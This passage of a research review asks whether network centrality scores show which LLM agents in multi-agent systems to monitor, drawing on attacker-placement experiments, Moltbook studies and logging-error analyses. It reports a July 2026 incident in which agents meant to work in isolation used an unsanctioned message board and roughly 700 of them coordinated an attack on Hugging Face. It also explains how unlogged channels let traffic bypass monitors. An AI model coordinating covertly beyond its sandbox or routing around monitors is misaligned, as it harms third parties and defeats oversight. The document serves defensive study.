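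Eigenvector centrality has had less attention. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, calculated it on a sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Most agents scored close to zero and a few scored much higher, which the researchers interpret as an influential core of "super spreaders". The structure of the graph may explain much of this pattern. Their figures for density and average degree imply about 380 agents, and these fell into 366 groups within which every agent could reach every other by following the links. Almost every agent was therefore alone in its group, so the graph had very few loops. If the calculation followed the direction of the links, most agents would score near zero for the same reason that agents in a one-way pipeline score zero.

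### Concentrated attention and changing leaders

A ranking is more useful if the same agents stay near the top. Two studies of Moltbook appear to disagree about whether the forum has dominant agents. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) analyzed a 2 February snapshot of 17,417 agents and found that the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate graph for each day up to 8 February and calculated PageRank on each. The top few agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first days and stayed low, and the agents at the top kept changing. They conclude that no lasting dominant agents emerged.

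Both findings can be true, because attention can be very unequal across the whole forum without any one agent, or any ten, receiving much of it. The top 10% of agents in Hou and Ji's snapshot account for half of all interactions, but that group has about 1,700 agents, so each averages roughly 0.03%. Li, Li and Zhou looked at no more than the top ten. A snapshot also cannot show whether the same agents would have been on top a day later.

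Part of the fall that Li, Li and Zhou report comes from the growing number of agents. Their first daily graph had 19 agents, so the top ten were bound to hold more than half of the total score. On 4 February there were 23,262 agents, and ten average agents would have held 0.04%. To count dominant agents, they sort the scores, find the largest gap between neighbouring scores and count every agent above it. One gap is nearly always the largest, so this method labels some agents dominant even when the scores are close together.

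Sending is far more concentrated than receiving in Li, Li and Zhou's data. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of the 1.84 million comments, while the ten agents that received the most comments got less than 2%. PageRank on these graphs gives higher scores to agents that receive comments, so it could not detect the dominance of a few senders. Some of the heavy commenters recur across the studies. FinallyOffline and a related account, Editor-in-Chief, are among the top ten senders in Li, Li and Zhou's data, are the top two by out-degree in Li, Ma and colleagues' data, and are among the top ten by hub score in Price and colleagues' data.

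The same agent, eudaemon_0, ranked first on PageRank in both Price and colleagues' and Li, Ma and colleagues' graphs, and received the most comments in Li, Li and Zhou's totals. But all three datasets include the same early days, so a burst of attention in the first week could account for its position in each.

A better test would list the top agents each day, separately for sending and receiving, and count how many were still on the list the next day. It should also repeat the count using only agents that were active on both days. Price and colleagues found that only 24% of accounts were active over a span of 24 hours or more, so some turnover may come from agents leaving rather than being overtaken. Until someone runs this test, an operator of an open forum should recalculate the scores often.

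Attention may also be a poor sign of influence. Li, Li and Zhou compared what agents posted before and after they commented on someone else's post. On average, agents' later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than their earlier posts were, and the results largely matched those for randomly chosen posts from the same day. The comparison measures gradual changes in what agents write about, so it does not rule out that a single malicious instruction could spread.

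### How language models come to favour prominent partners

Several things could produce hubs on a forum like Moltbook. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of posting agents received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, against 1.9 for the latest quarter. This fits preferential attachment, in which agents attract more attention because they are already popular. But early agents also had more time to collect votes and fewer competitors.

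Experiments can separate these explanations more easily. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asked four older language models to choose partners in growing networks, and collected more than a million decisions. Each network grew from four members to 1,500. Each newcomer saw a list of 10 or 50 randomly chosen members, with the number of connections each one had, and picked two, three or five. The models consistently favoured the best-connected members, but the list gave only connection counts, so they might choose differently when they need a partner for a task. When the list also gave each member's politics or religion, the models favoured similar members and the network split into groups.

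*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studies agents whose task is either to answer questions together or to debate. The agents are of two types, which differ in their underlying model or their instructions. At each step, a program called the administrator proposes pairs of agents. One agent in each pair sends a message, and the recipient decides how much further communication the link deserves, measured in tokens, rounds of discussion and reasoning effort.

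The administrator proposes the more prominent type more often. For a type *R*, the probability that it supplies the recipient is

(*D<sub>R</sub>* + *δN<sub>R</sub>*) / (*D* + *δN*)

Here *D<sub>R</sub>* is the communication that type *R* has received so far and *D* is the total for both types. *N<sub>R</sub>* and *N* are the corresponding numbers of agents, and *δ* is a constant that gives less prominent agents some chance of being selected. If type *R* has received 80 of 100 units, each type has 10 agents, and *δ* is 1, the probability is 90/120, or 75%.

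Every step adds the same total amount of communication. Type *R*'s share after *t* steps, *θ<sub>t</sub>*, is therefore a running average:

*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *θ<sub>t</sub>* + (Δ − *θ<sub>t</sub>*)/(*t* + 1)

Δ is type *R*'s share of the communication added in the new step. Zhang and Krishnamurthy write its expected value as *F*(*θ*), a function of the type's current share *θ*. The share stops drifting when *θ* = *F*(*θ*). For example, if *F*(*θ*) is 0.3 + 0.6*θ*, a type with half of past communication can expect 60% of the next step's, and its share rises until it reaches 75%. The full model tracks incoming and outgoing communication together. If *F* always brings two different starting shares closer together, there is only one point where the drift stops, and the network approaches it from any start. An early lead would then fade, but the effect of a steady preference for one type would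 last.

The experiments measured an agent type's influence as its outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication. Stronger models usually gained more influence than weaker ones from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 over GPT-4.1-mini. However, agents told to explain answers generally gained more influence than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. An operator therefore cannot assume that the agents at the centre of a self-organised network are the most capable.

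However, the administrator's rule builds in some of the preference for prominent types that the experiments find. Proposing both types equally often would show how much of that preference comes from the models' own choices. The administrator also chooses at random among agents of the same type, so the model can explain why one type becomes prominent, but not why a single agent such as eudaemon_0 does.

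### Small designed systems

Most designed agent systems are far smaller and more regular than Moltbook, and many of their agents have the same centrality score. In a ring or a complete mesh, all agents score the same on each measure, so the correlation between two measures is undefined.

A hierarchy in which a coordinator directs three team leads, and each lead directs three workers, has 13 agents but only three kinds of position.

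| Position | Number of agents | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | 3 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Team lead | 3 | 4 | 30 | 0.82 |
| Worker | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Betweenness, eigenvector and degree centrality all rank the workers last, and differ only in whether they rank the coordinator or the leads first. An operator who can watch four agents would choose the same four with any of them. An operator who can watch only two would choose the coordinator and one lead using betweenness or eigenvector centrality, but two leads using degree. Software that prints a strict ranking may list the tied leads alphabetically, so the operator has to choose among them by what their teams do.

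## Does an agent's position predict the harm it can do?

The third premise of the argument for watching central agents is that compromising them does more damage than compromising other agents. If this is false, an operator gains nothing by watching them, even if every centrality measure picks out the same agents. Researchers have tested the premise on language-model agents by putting the same error or attacker in different positions and comparing the results. Most of them describe a position by the network's layout or the agent's number of links, and only one of the experiments below compares calculated eigenvector scores with measured damage.

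### The hub and the edge of a star

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in systems with a star layout, built with CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for multi-agent systems. An error that started at the hub infected the whole system in both frameworks. When the error started at a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

Xie and colleagues also derive a rule for finding the most dangerous starting point for an error. In the kind of infection model described earlier, an error's early growth follows the leading eigenvector, so they choose the agent with the highest eigenvector score. The rule works when every channel runs both ways, as in their star networks. But on a one-way graph, their formula counts incoming links, so it picks out the agents most likely to catch an error rather than those that would spread it furthest.

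An experiment on a star network cannot distinguish this rule from the alternatives, because the hub also ranks first by degree and betweenness. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, come closer by adding a third position. They put one attacker among six agents and told it to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. They tested six language models on two sets of questions, one on common sense and one on choosing software tools. On questions that all the honest agents got right with no attacker, they counted how often those agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The table compares the average switching rates with the attacker's centrality scores. The eigenvector column gives the attacker's share of the network's total score.

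| Attacker's position | Links | Betweenness (maximum 10) | Eigenvector share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 5 | 10 | 0.31 | 65% |
| Any agent in a complete network | 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 24% |

The attacker in the complete network has as many links as the hub but succeeds half as often, so degree alone does not explain the damage. Betweenness separates the hub from the other two positions but cannot distinguish those two, because it is zero for both. Eigenvector centrality ranks all three correctly by damage, but three positions are too few to establish a pattern, and they do not all come from the same network.

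Two systems with the same star layout can also differ greatly in how often attacks succeed. Xie and colleagues presented false claims as company policy or as verified by an administrator. These attacks succeeded every time in LangGraph on all three kinds of task, but only 32% to 52% of the time in CrewAI. The same claims stated plainly succeeded at most 12% of the time in either system. Centrality scores are identical in all these cases, so an operator cannot use them to tell which system is more vulnerable.

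### A direct test of eigenvector centrality

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran six GPT-4o-mini agents, including one attacker that argued for a wrong answer. They tracked the accuracy of the other five over ten turns in five layouts, and calculated the attacker's eigenvector centrality in each. The table shows the results for 153 true-or-false factual statements.

| Layout and attacker's place | Attacker's eigenvector centrality | Accuracy, first turn | Accuracy, tenth turn |
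|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, at one end | 0.232 | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Complete network | 0.408 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Ring | 0.408 | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Tree, at the root | 0.512 | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Star, at the centre | 0.544 | 95.0% | 66.8% |

With an attacker, accuracy in the star fell by 29.7% of its starting value. Without one, it finished at 92.9%. The published scores match a centre with five outer agents that are also linked to one another in a ring, so the layout was not a pure star.

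The more central the attacker, the lower the final accuracy, apart from the tie between the ring and the complete network. Yu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, and got −0.90 for the factual statements, −0.90 for common-sense questions and 0.10 for mathematics. They interpret the negative values as evidence that eigenvector centrality fails to reflect safety. But lower accuracy means more harm, so a strong negative correlation is what we should expect if more central attackers do more harm.

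They preferred their own measure, the share of shortest paths on which the attacker sends a message. It is similar to betweenness but also counts paths that start at the attacker. They report a correlation of +0.70 for it on the factual statements, but the correlation calculated from their published scores is −0.7, so they seem to have reversed the sign for this measure but not for eigenvector centrality. When the signs are treated the same way, eigenvector centrality predicts the damage on these statements slightly better than their measure does.

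The main weakness of this test is that the layout changed along with the attacker's position. Accuracy might have been lower in the star because of the attacker's position or because the star has twice as many links as the chain. Yu and colleagues partly separated these effects on the common-sense questions by moving the attacker within a layout.

| Layout | Attacker's place | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
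| Star | Centre | 53.5% |
| Star | Edge | 55.5% |
| Tree | Root | 57.5% |
| Tree | Root's left child | 58.0% |
| Chain | End | 65.4% |
| Chain | Second from the end | 67.5% |

Only the star supports the premise. In the chain, the second agent scores higher than the end agent on degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, but the attacker did less damage in the second position. The same is true of the tree if the left child has two children of its own, as is usual when a binary tree has six members. The gaps in damage are about two points or less on 127 questions, so they could easily be due to chance. They are also much smaller than the gaps between layouts, which suggests that the layout accounts for much of the strong correlation.

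The choice of model mattered more than either. When Yu and colleagues repeated the factual test with Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy fell to 28.6% in the chain, the safest layout, whereas GPT-4o-mini had finished at 66.8% in the most dangerous layout.

### Stubborn agents in a population of 10,000

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position on a much larger scale in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using the naming game. In this game, two linked agents meet and each says one of two words, such as "tall" or "short". They gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if the words differ. Each agent bases its choice on its last five meetings. The agents usually come to agree as a population, although nobody tells them to.

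Each agent used a stored policy instead of querying a language model. Flint and colleagues had previously described every possible memory to four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and recorded each model's probability of producing each word. The simulation looked up these probabilities, which made it feasible to simulate 10,000 agents.

Passaro and colleagues tested how easily a minority could overturn an established word. They started every ordinary agent with a memory full of agreement on that word and made a fraction of the population always say the other word. They placed these stubborn agents at the hubs, at random or in the positions with the fewest links, for 88 combinations of model, word pair and starting word. The critical share is the smallest fraction of stubborn agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs.

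The two networks studied had very different hubs. In the more unequal network, agents had between 4 and 100 links, and about half had only 4 or 5. In the other, 84% had 4 or 5. The table gives the median critical share for each placement. It also gives the stubborn agents' share of all link ends, which follows from how links are distributed in each network.

| Placement | Unequal network: critical share | Unequal network: share of link ends | More equal network: critical share | More equal network: share of link ends |
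|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

In the unequal network, an attacker would need about 260 hubs, 1,600 random agents or 3,490 poorly linked ones. In all three cases, the stubborn agents hold nearly the same share of link ends, about one in six. Each meeting uses one link chosen at random, so an ordinary agent can expect a stubborn partner in about one meeting in six. An attacker needs fewer hubs because each one takes part in so many meetings, and this advantage can be measured by counting links, without betweenness or eigenvector centrality. The calculation uses medians, so individual word pairs may differ.

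A control experiment by Passaro and colleagues suggests the same, although they used it to study how a population first reaches agreement and did not report it for stubborn minorities. They kept each agent's number of links but reshuffled everyone's partners before every meeting. Without reshuffling, hubs reached a given success rate slightly before poorly linked agents. At a success rate of 80%, reshuffling left that lead almost unchanged, so it came from the hubs' number of meetings and not from who their neighbours were. Neighbours mattered earlier, because a poorly linked agent could settle on a word with its few regular partners. At a success rate of 60%, reshuffling delayed those agents by 15% and the hubs by 4%.

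No condition reversed the order of the three placements, but some barely depended on placement. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 stubborn agents were enough to overturn the word Llama favoured less. In two other pairs, one of the words collapsed without any stubborn agents, so two of the 88 values behind each median are zero. By contrast, 27 conditions needed stubborn agents to make up at least 95% of the population. Seven of these needed the whole population to be stubborn, and all seven were conditions that placed stubborn agents in poorly linked positions.

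The model's bias toward one word could outweigh an agent's position. With random placement on the unequal network, the median critical share for Llama was about 0.1% when the model was biased against the established word and 25.6% when it was biased toward it. An operator who knew only the graph could not predict this difference.

The stored policies also limit what the experiment can show about real agents, because they cannot ask for a reason or notice that one partner keeps disagreeing with everyone else. They have no evidence to check, since neither word is correct. The results apply best to agents settling on an arbitrary convention, such as a file format or a label, and less well to agents weighing a false claim. The networks are random apart from the number of links each agent has, so degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality probably rank the hubs in a similar order.

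### Reach and redundancy

An agent with many links can send a false claim to more listeners, but if those listeners also have many links, they can compare the claim with what others tell them. The damage depends on how many agents listen to the attacker and how many other sources each listener has.

One calculation combines the two. Suppose every agent in the eight-agent company divides its attention equally among its neighbours. D then receives a third of the attention of each of A, B and C and half of E's, a total of 1.5. F receives half of E's attention and all of G's and H's, a total of 2.5. A receives 0.92, E 0.58 and G 0.33. F ranks first, although D has more links, because G and H have no other neighbours.

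The same effect explains why the attacker in the complete network did half as well as the hub despite having equal reach. Abedini and colleagues model it with an extension of DeGroot's averaging, called the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents keep some attachment to their starting opinions. An agent that never changes its mind therefore gains only part of the final average opinion, instead of converting everyone. If *N* is the number of agents and *ψ* is the weight that honest agents end up giving to what they hear, a stubborn hub's share is

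*r*<sub>hub</sub> = 1/*N* + *ψ*(*N* − 1)/*N*

The first term is the hub's own opinion, and the second is its effect on the others. In a complete network, honest agents give the attacker only a fraction *w* of their attention to neighbours, and its share is

*r*<sub>complete</sub> = 1/*N* + *wψ*(*N* − 1) / (*N*(1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*)))

With six agents, *ψ* at 0.5 and attention divided equally, the attacker's share is 58% at the hub of a star, 31% in the complete network and 23% at the edge of a star. With 100 agents, it is still 51% at the hub, but about 2% in the complete network and 1% at the edge. Adding honest agents therefore shrinks an attacker's share in the complete network but barely changes it at the hub. An attacker at the hub also stops the honest agents from hearing one another. In the experiments, going from four agents to eight generally lowered the attack success rate, and helped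 least when the attacker was the hub. The model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the questions.

Xie and colleagues found much less protection from extra sources. In mesh systems built with AutoGen and CAMEL, a single planted error reached every agent within about three steps. Their infection model has no place for dilution. If each of an agent's infected neighbours passes on the error with probability *β*, and *k* neighbours are infected, the chance that the agent adopts it in a given round is

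1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *β* at 0.37, the value fitted for a mesh, an agent with one infected neighbour has a 37% chance of becoming infected, and an agent with five has a 90% chance. Honest neighbours don't change these chances unless they contradict the error.

The two studies may conflict because their false claims were not equally easy to check. Abedini and colleagues counted only questions that all the honest agents ended up answering correctly when no attacker was present, so the honest agents probably gave one another evidence against the attacker's claim. One of the errors that Xie and colleagues planted was a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, which the other agents could do little to check. Yu and colleagues found a similar difference between types of question. With one attacker, the complete network had the highest final accuracy of the five layouts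 on mathematics problems (85.8%) but only the third highest on common-sense questions, where reworking the problem helps less.

Extra sources also protect an agent only while most of them are honest. With five attackers, accuracy in Yu and colleagues' complete network fell to 44% on the mathematics problems. Sources that repeat one another add little protection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, warns that a group can agree strongly even when its evidence is not independent. In the company, A, B and C could all tell D the same account number because they had read the same doctored page, and D's three sources would protect it no better than one.

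### Position, role and authority

An agent's position is where it sits in the graph. Its role is the work the operator gives it, its access is what it can read, and its authority is what it can do without asking anyone. G is at the edge of the graph but has the authority to pay invoices.

Suppose the operator is concerned only about theft through G, and each channel has a 50% chance of passing on a false payment instruction. If G is compromised, the thief can make the payment directly. Otherwise, the instruction has a 50% chance of reaching G from F, 25% from E or H, 12.5% from D and about 9% from A, B or C. Ranking the agents by the danger they pose nearly reverses their order by eigenvector centrality, which puts D first and G joint last. If the company then required human approval for payments to new accounts, the danger from every agent would fall sharply, but the links and centrality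 scores would stay the same.

*SoK* describes attacks in which outside content enters the system, passes through agents that others trust, and reaches an agent with permission to run code or send e-mail. The attacker needs a route to one such agent, and other agents that adopt the message along the way may not add to the damage.

Experiments are harder to interpret because position and authority often go together. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) found that tampering with messages did more harm at the higher levels of a tree than lower down, and suggested that the higher agents had more influence on the final decision. Those agents may also be more central, so the result could reflect either their authority or their position. The hubs that Xie and colleagues attacked were managers and supervisors, whose messages the workers were supposed to follow.

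Hagag and colleagues tested 13 configurations that varied in roles, layout and memory, on tasks that involved controlling a browser, using a desktop computer or writing code. The threat was a malicious user who asked the system for something harmful, so the study did not compare compromised agents in different positions. It does show how much the danger of a layout can depend on the task. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that the systems completed using GPT-4o.

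| Layout | Browser tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% |

The star was the most dangerous layout for browser tasks and the least dangerous for coding. One likely reason is that layouts differ in how much of the original request each agent sees. In a mesh, every agent may see the whole request and can refuse it, while the last agent in a chain sees only the previous agent's output. Hagag and colleagues also point out that safety judgements may become merely advisory if the agents that make them come before the agents with the power to act. Dividing the work also had opposite effects in the two settings. A single agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks, while a system with two specialists completed 38%. On harmful coding tasks, going from two specialists to four reduced the completion rate from 25.6% to 17.5%.

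How far a false belief spreads is also a poor measure of harm. *Colosseum* (2026) tested agents scheduling meetings while several attackers repeated a false claim, such as that one agent was away all week. With more attackers, more agents believed the claim in most layouts, but the overall schedule suffered less than the spread of the belief would suggest. When each attacker lied about a different agent, the lies spread less widely but damaged the schedule more.

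A central agent's effect also depends on how capable it is. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's self-organising networks, true evidence spread when stronger models had become prominent, while invented claims increased when weaker ones had. A central agent can therefore help correct errors as well as spread them, and replacing a weak one with a stronger one may do more good than monitoring it.

### What a decisive test would compare

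A decisive test needs an irregular network in which the two measures rank agents differently. The eight-agent company would do, because E has higher betweenness than A but lower eigenvector centrality. Researchers would plant the same false claim at each of the eight positions, using the same model and wording every time. They would then repeat the experiment with the roles and permissions moved to different positions, so that D, for example, sometimes had G's authority. With eight arrangements of roles and 100 tasks for each combination of position and arrangement, this would take 6,400 attacked runs, plus normal runs for comparison.

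In *MESA*, Li and colleagues found that features of the graph alone identified damaging channels little better than chance. They ran a task normally, then repeated it while replacing the messages on one channel with relevant but false information. Every other agent carried on as usual and could ignore, change or amplify what it received. Researchers could test agents' positions in the same way by replacing everything that one agent sends.

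Researchers should record how many agents adopt the claim and how much it damages the task, and they should test delegated work separately from debates. Betweenness will probably predict harm better in delegated work, and eigenvector centrality in long debates. Researchers should also compare a fixed number of messages per agent with a fixed number per channel, since hubs in the naming game were powerful because they had more meetings.

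The test should then compare each measure with two simpler rankings, one by number of links and one by permissions. If betweenness or eigenvector centrality predicts the damage no better than these two rankings combined, an operator can leave it out. The test would also need several networks, because a measure could do well by luck on eight positions in one network.

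## When the recorded graph leaves out real channels

The argument for watching central agents depends on two assumptions, that the operator's logs include the channels that matter and that small gaps in the logs barely change the centrality ranking. A single missing link can make both assumptions false.

### One missing link

Suppose A saves its findings in a folder that F also reads, and the operator's log covers messages but not files. The recorded graph is then the same eight-agent company as before, but the actual graph has an eleventh link, between A and F. The table compares the scores on the two graphs.

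| Agent | Betweenness, recorded | Betweenness, actual | Random-walk betweenness, recorded | Random-walk betweenness, actual | Eigenvector, recorded | Eigenvector, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| E | 12 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 4.7 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| F | 11 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| A | 0 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| B, C (each) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
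| G, H (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

An operator with one monitor, relying on recorded betweenness, would put it on D or E. In either place, the monitor would miss a false account number that A picked up from a doctored web page and saved in the folder, because F could read it directly from the folder. F keeps its high score because G and H still have no other link. Random-walk betweenness changes in the same direction but by less, since E still carries some of the traffic between the two sides.

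Eigenvector centrality changes less than betweenness for every agent except F, which overtakes E. The four research agents hold most of the total score, and the links among them have not changed. This stability is of limited use to an operator worried about payments, because A's score rises only from 0.91 to 1.00 even though A has gained a direct route to the agent that instructs G.

### Studies of random errors

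In 2003, Costenbader and Valente drew random samples from 59 real directed networks to test how missing data affected 11 centrality measures, according to *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025). *The Robustness of SNA Metrics* (2012), a blog post that quotes their conclusions, reports that for some measures the sample scores correlated fairly well with the true ones, although the absolute differences were sometimes substantial.

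Eigenvector centrality was stable enough under sampling that Costenbader and Valente suggested it might be the best choice for incomplete data. They cautioned, however, that many of the original surveys let people name at most five others, so most entries in the adjacency matrix were zeros, and sampling preserved them. Agents that can write to anyone have no such limit, so the result may not apply to their logs.

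Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, introduced controlled errors into computer-generated random networks of various sizes and densities, testing missing links, missing members, false links and false members separately. Accuracy declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased, and degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality behaved almost identically. Dense networks withstood most errors best, but sparse networks gave more accurate scores when links were missing.

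Shvydun's more recent tests found larger differences between measures. The tests covered 16 measures and 113 real or fictional networks, most with fewer than 100 members. Shvydun removed or added between 1% and 30% of the links and generated 1,000 altered versions of each network for each kind of change. Degree remained one of the steadiest measures. With 30% of links removed, its rankings had an average Kendall correlation of at least 0.78 with the originals. Betweenness was among the most sensitive measures, because a change in one link can reroute many shortest paths.

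The tests that added links are closer to an operator's problem, since the actual graph is the recorded graph plus any links missing from the log. Shvydun compared the five top-ranked members before and after each change, dividing the number of names on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged more than 0.82 for degree and PageRank; for comparison, two lists with four names in common would score 0.67. Random-walk betweenness was one of the steadier measures when links were removed, but one of the more sensitive when they were added.

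The results probably differ from the 2006 results partly because the networks differ. Links in a random network are largely interchangeable, while a real network may depend on a few links between groups. About 44% of Shvydun's networks connect film characters who appear in the same scenes, so neither study's networks closely resemble a system of agents with assigned jobs. Simulations in *Measurement error in network data*, run on an online social network and a citation network, suggest that scores are less reliable when a few members have most of the links and a member's neighbours tend to be linked to one another. A system with a few coordinators and several close-knit teams has both features, so its scores may be less reliable too.

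Averages can also hide rare but severe errors. Suppose the company's ten original links are the actual graph, and the log omits one of them. Eight of the ten possible omissions leave D, E and F as the top three by betweenness. But if the log omits D–E, D and E both score 0 and F scores 3. If it omits E–F, D scores 3, F scores 1 and E scores 0. In these two cases the operator would have a warning, because the research agents would appear cut off from the agents that carry out their requests, but there is no such warning when the link between A and F is missing.

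Logs also don't lose links at random. Moltbook's public data, for example, cut off long comment threads and so lost links mainly to popular authors. Shvydun therefore also tried adding links mostly between members who were well connected, close to each other, or had neighbours in common. Random additions disturbed the rankings most, but the relative order of the measures changed little. The rule based on common neighbours would never have added the link between A and F, because A and F have no neighbours in common.

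### Small errors in link weights

An operator can have every link in the log and still get its weight slightly wrong. Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, proved how much such errors can matter. They call a measure *C* stable if, for each graph *G*, there is a constant *K* such that

|*C<sub>G</sub>*(*v*) − *C<sub>H</sub>*(*v*)| ≤ *K* × *d*(*G*, *H*)

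for every agent *v* and every graph *H* that has the same agents and links but possibly different weights. The distance *d*(*G*, *H*) is the sum of all the differences in weight, counting each direction of a link separately. Stability therefore means that a small error in the weights can cause only a proportionately small error in the scores.

Betweenness fails this test. In Segarra and Ribeiro's example, two relays connect two groups of three by equally long routes. Counting both directions, 18 pairs depend on the relays, so each relay scores 9. If changing two links by a tiny amount *ε* makes one route longer, the score of the relay on that route drops to 0. The distance between the two graphs is 4*ε*, and the ratio 9/(4*ε*) grows without limit as *ε* shrinks, so no constant *K* can work. Betweenness is also discontinuous, because the score drops by 9 however small the error is.

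Eigenvector centrality is stable on connected, undirected graphs, with

*K* = 4 / (*λ*<sub>1</sub> − *λ*<sub>2</sub>)

where *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> are the two largest eigenvalues and the squared scores add up to 1. The proof divides errors into two sizes. If the error is large relative to the gap between the eigenvalues, the formula allows a change of at least 1, which no score can exceed anyway. If the error is small, a standard theorem limits how far the leading eigenvector can turn.

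In the company, the eigenvalues are about 3.10 and 1.74, so *K* is about 3. If one link's weight changes from 1 to 1.01, the distance is 0.02, and no score can change by more than about 0.06, compared with D's score of 0.52 on this scale. But the theorem does not cover a missing link, because it compares graphs with the same links. Even if the operator treated the missing link as a change in weight from 0 to 1, the formula would allow a change of almost 6, which is too large to rule out any change in the scores.

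The guarantee is also weak when the two largest eigenvalues are close together. Suppose two teams of four agents have links of weight 1 between all their members, and a single link of weight 0.01 joins the teams. The teams have equal scores. Making every link within one team 1% heavier reduces the other team's scores to about 8% of the first team's. Eigenvector centrality is still stable by the definition, but *K* is about 800. An operator with several separate teams should check the gap between the two largest eigenvalues before trusting small differences in traffic.

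Segarra and Ribeiro propose a stable alternative to betweenness. For each pair of other agents, it measures how much longer the shortest path becomes when agent *v* is removed, then adds up the increases. An agent scores zero if it has an equally good substitute and high if removing it forces long detours. The measure is finite for every agent only if the network stays connected whichever agent is removed. In the recorded company, D, E and F have infinite scores because removing any one of them cuts the company in two.

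With the link between A and F included, F's score is still infinite, but A scores 6, D scores 2 and E scores 0, counting each pair once. Leaving out that one link therefore makes E look indispensable when the company could do without it. The measure is stable under errors in weights, but that stability can't be relied on when links are missing from the log.

Segarra and Ribeiro also simulated random networks, changing every weight by up to 1%. In networks of 100 members, the member whose rank changed most moved an average of 5.9 places under betweenness, 2.7 under the stable alternative and 2.0 under eigenvector centrality. The top five by betweenness kept their exact order in about 60% of networks, compared with 75% to 95% for the other measures. Some of those changes only swapped members within the top five, which would not affect an operator who watches all five agents. For measures other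 than betweenness, missing links seem to be a greater problem than inaccurate weights. Shvydun tested five such measures on weighted networks and found average correlations of at least 0.89 with the original rankings, even when weights were wrong by up to 30%.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which they were meant to work in isolation. The declared graph had no links, so every agent had a degree and a betweenness of zero. Eigenvector centrality could not rank them either, because any list of numbers is an eigenvector of a matrix of zeros. But on 8 July some agents began exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board, and over the next few days the number using it grew to roughly 1,200. About 700 of them used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

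Wijk and colleagues later reconstructed much of this communication from the messages and from records of the agents' work. Of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files, about 25,000 named a particular recipient, and each of these gives a link from one agent to another. A post addressed to no one in particular might have had one reader or hundreds, so an analyst also needs to know who read it.

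Even the nodes were hard to identify. The investigators first thought a leading coordinator's name referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, and they learned it was an agent's name only when they received fuller records. *Measurement error in network data* treats mistakes of this kind as a separate category, in which an analyst merges two members into one or splits one into two. Either mistake can make a false broker appear in the graph or hide a real one.

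That coordinator sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July as others became more active. The agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator, directly or through intermediaries. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Counting only the coordinator's own messages would understate its reach, which is one reason to use a measure that follows chains of delegation. Such a measure still cannot show how much the coordinator changed what happened, because many agents were already pursuing the same projects.

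This agent was also not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. An AI analysis identified the eleven most important coordinators, and all of their runs had ended by early on 12 July. Activity on the board then fell sharply, which is consistent with the network depending on them. But two other things could also explain the drop: a large share of the other agents stopped at about the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack had not produced the information the agents wanted. To isolate the coordinators' effect, an experiment would have to stop only them and compare the result with stopping the same number of agents at random.

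The investigators' own graph was also incomplete. Some agents communicated through channels it did not cover, although this was probably a small minority of the traffic, and most of the records were missing some of the agent's activity. OpenAI could not have used the graph it had designed to rank these agents in advance, but it could have taken a random sample without knowing the links. A random 12% of the 1,200 agents would have been 144 participants, and even a random 1% of all the agents OpenAI launched would probably have included several.

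### Shared folders, stores and tools

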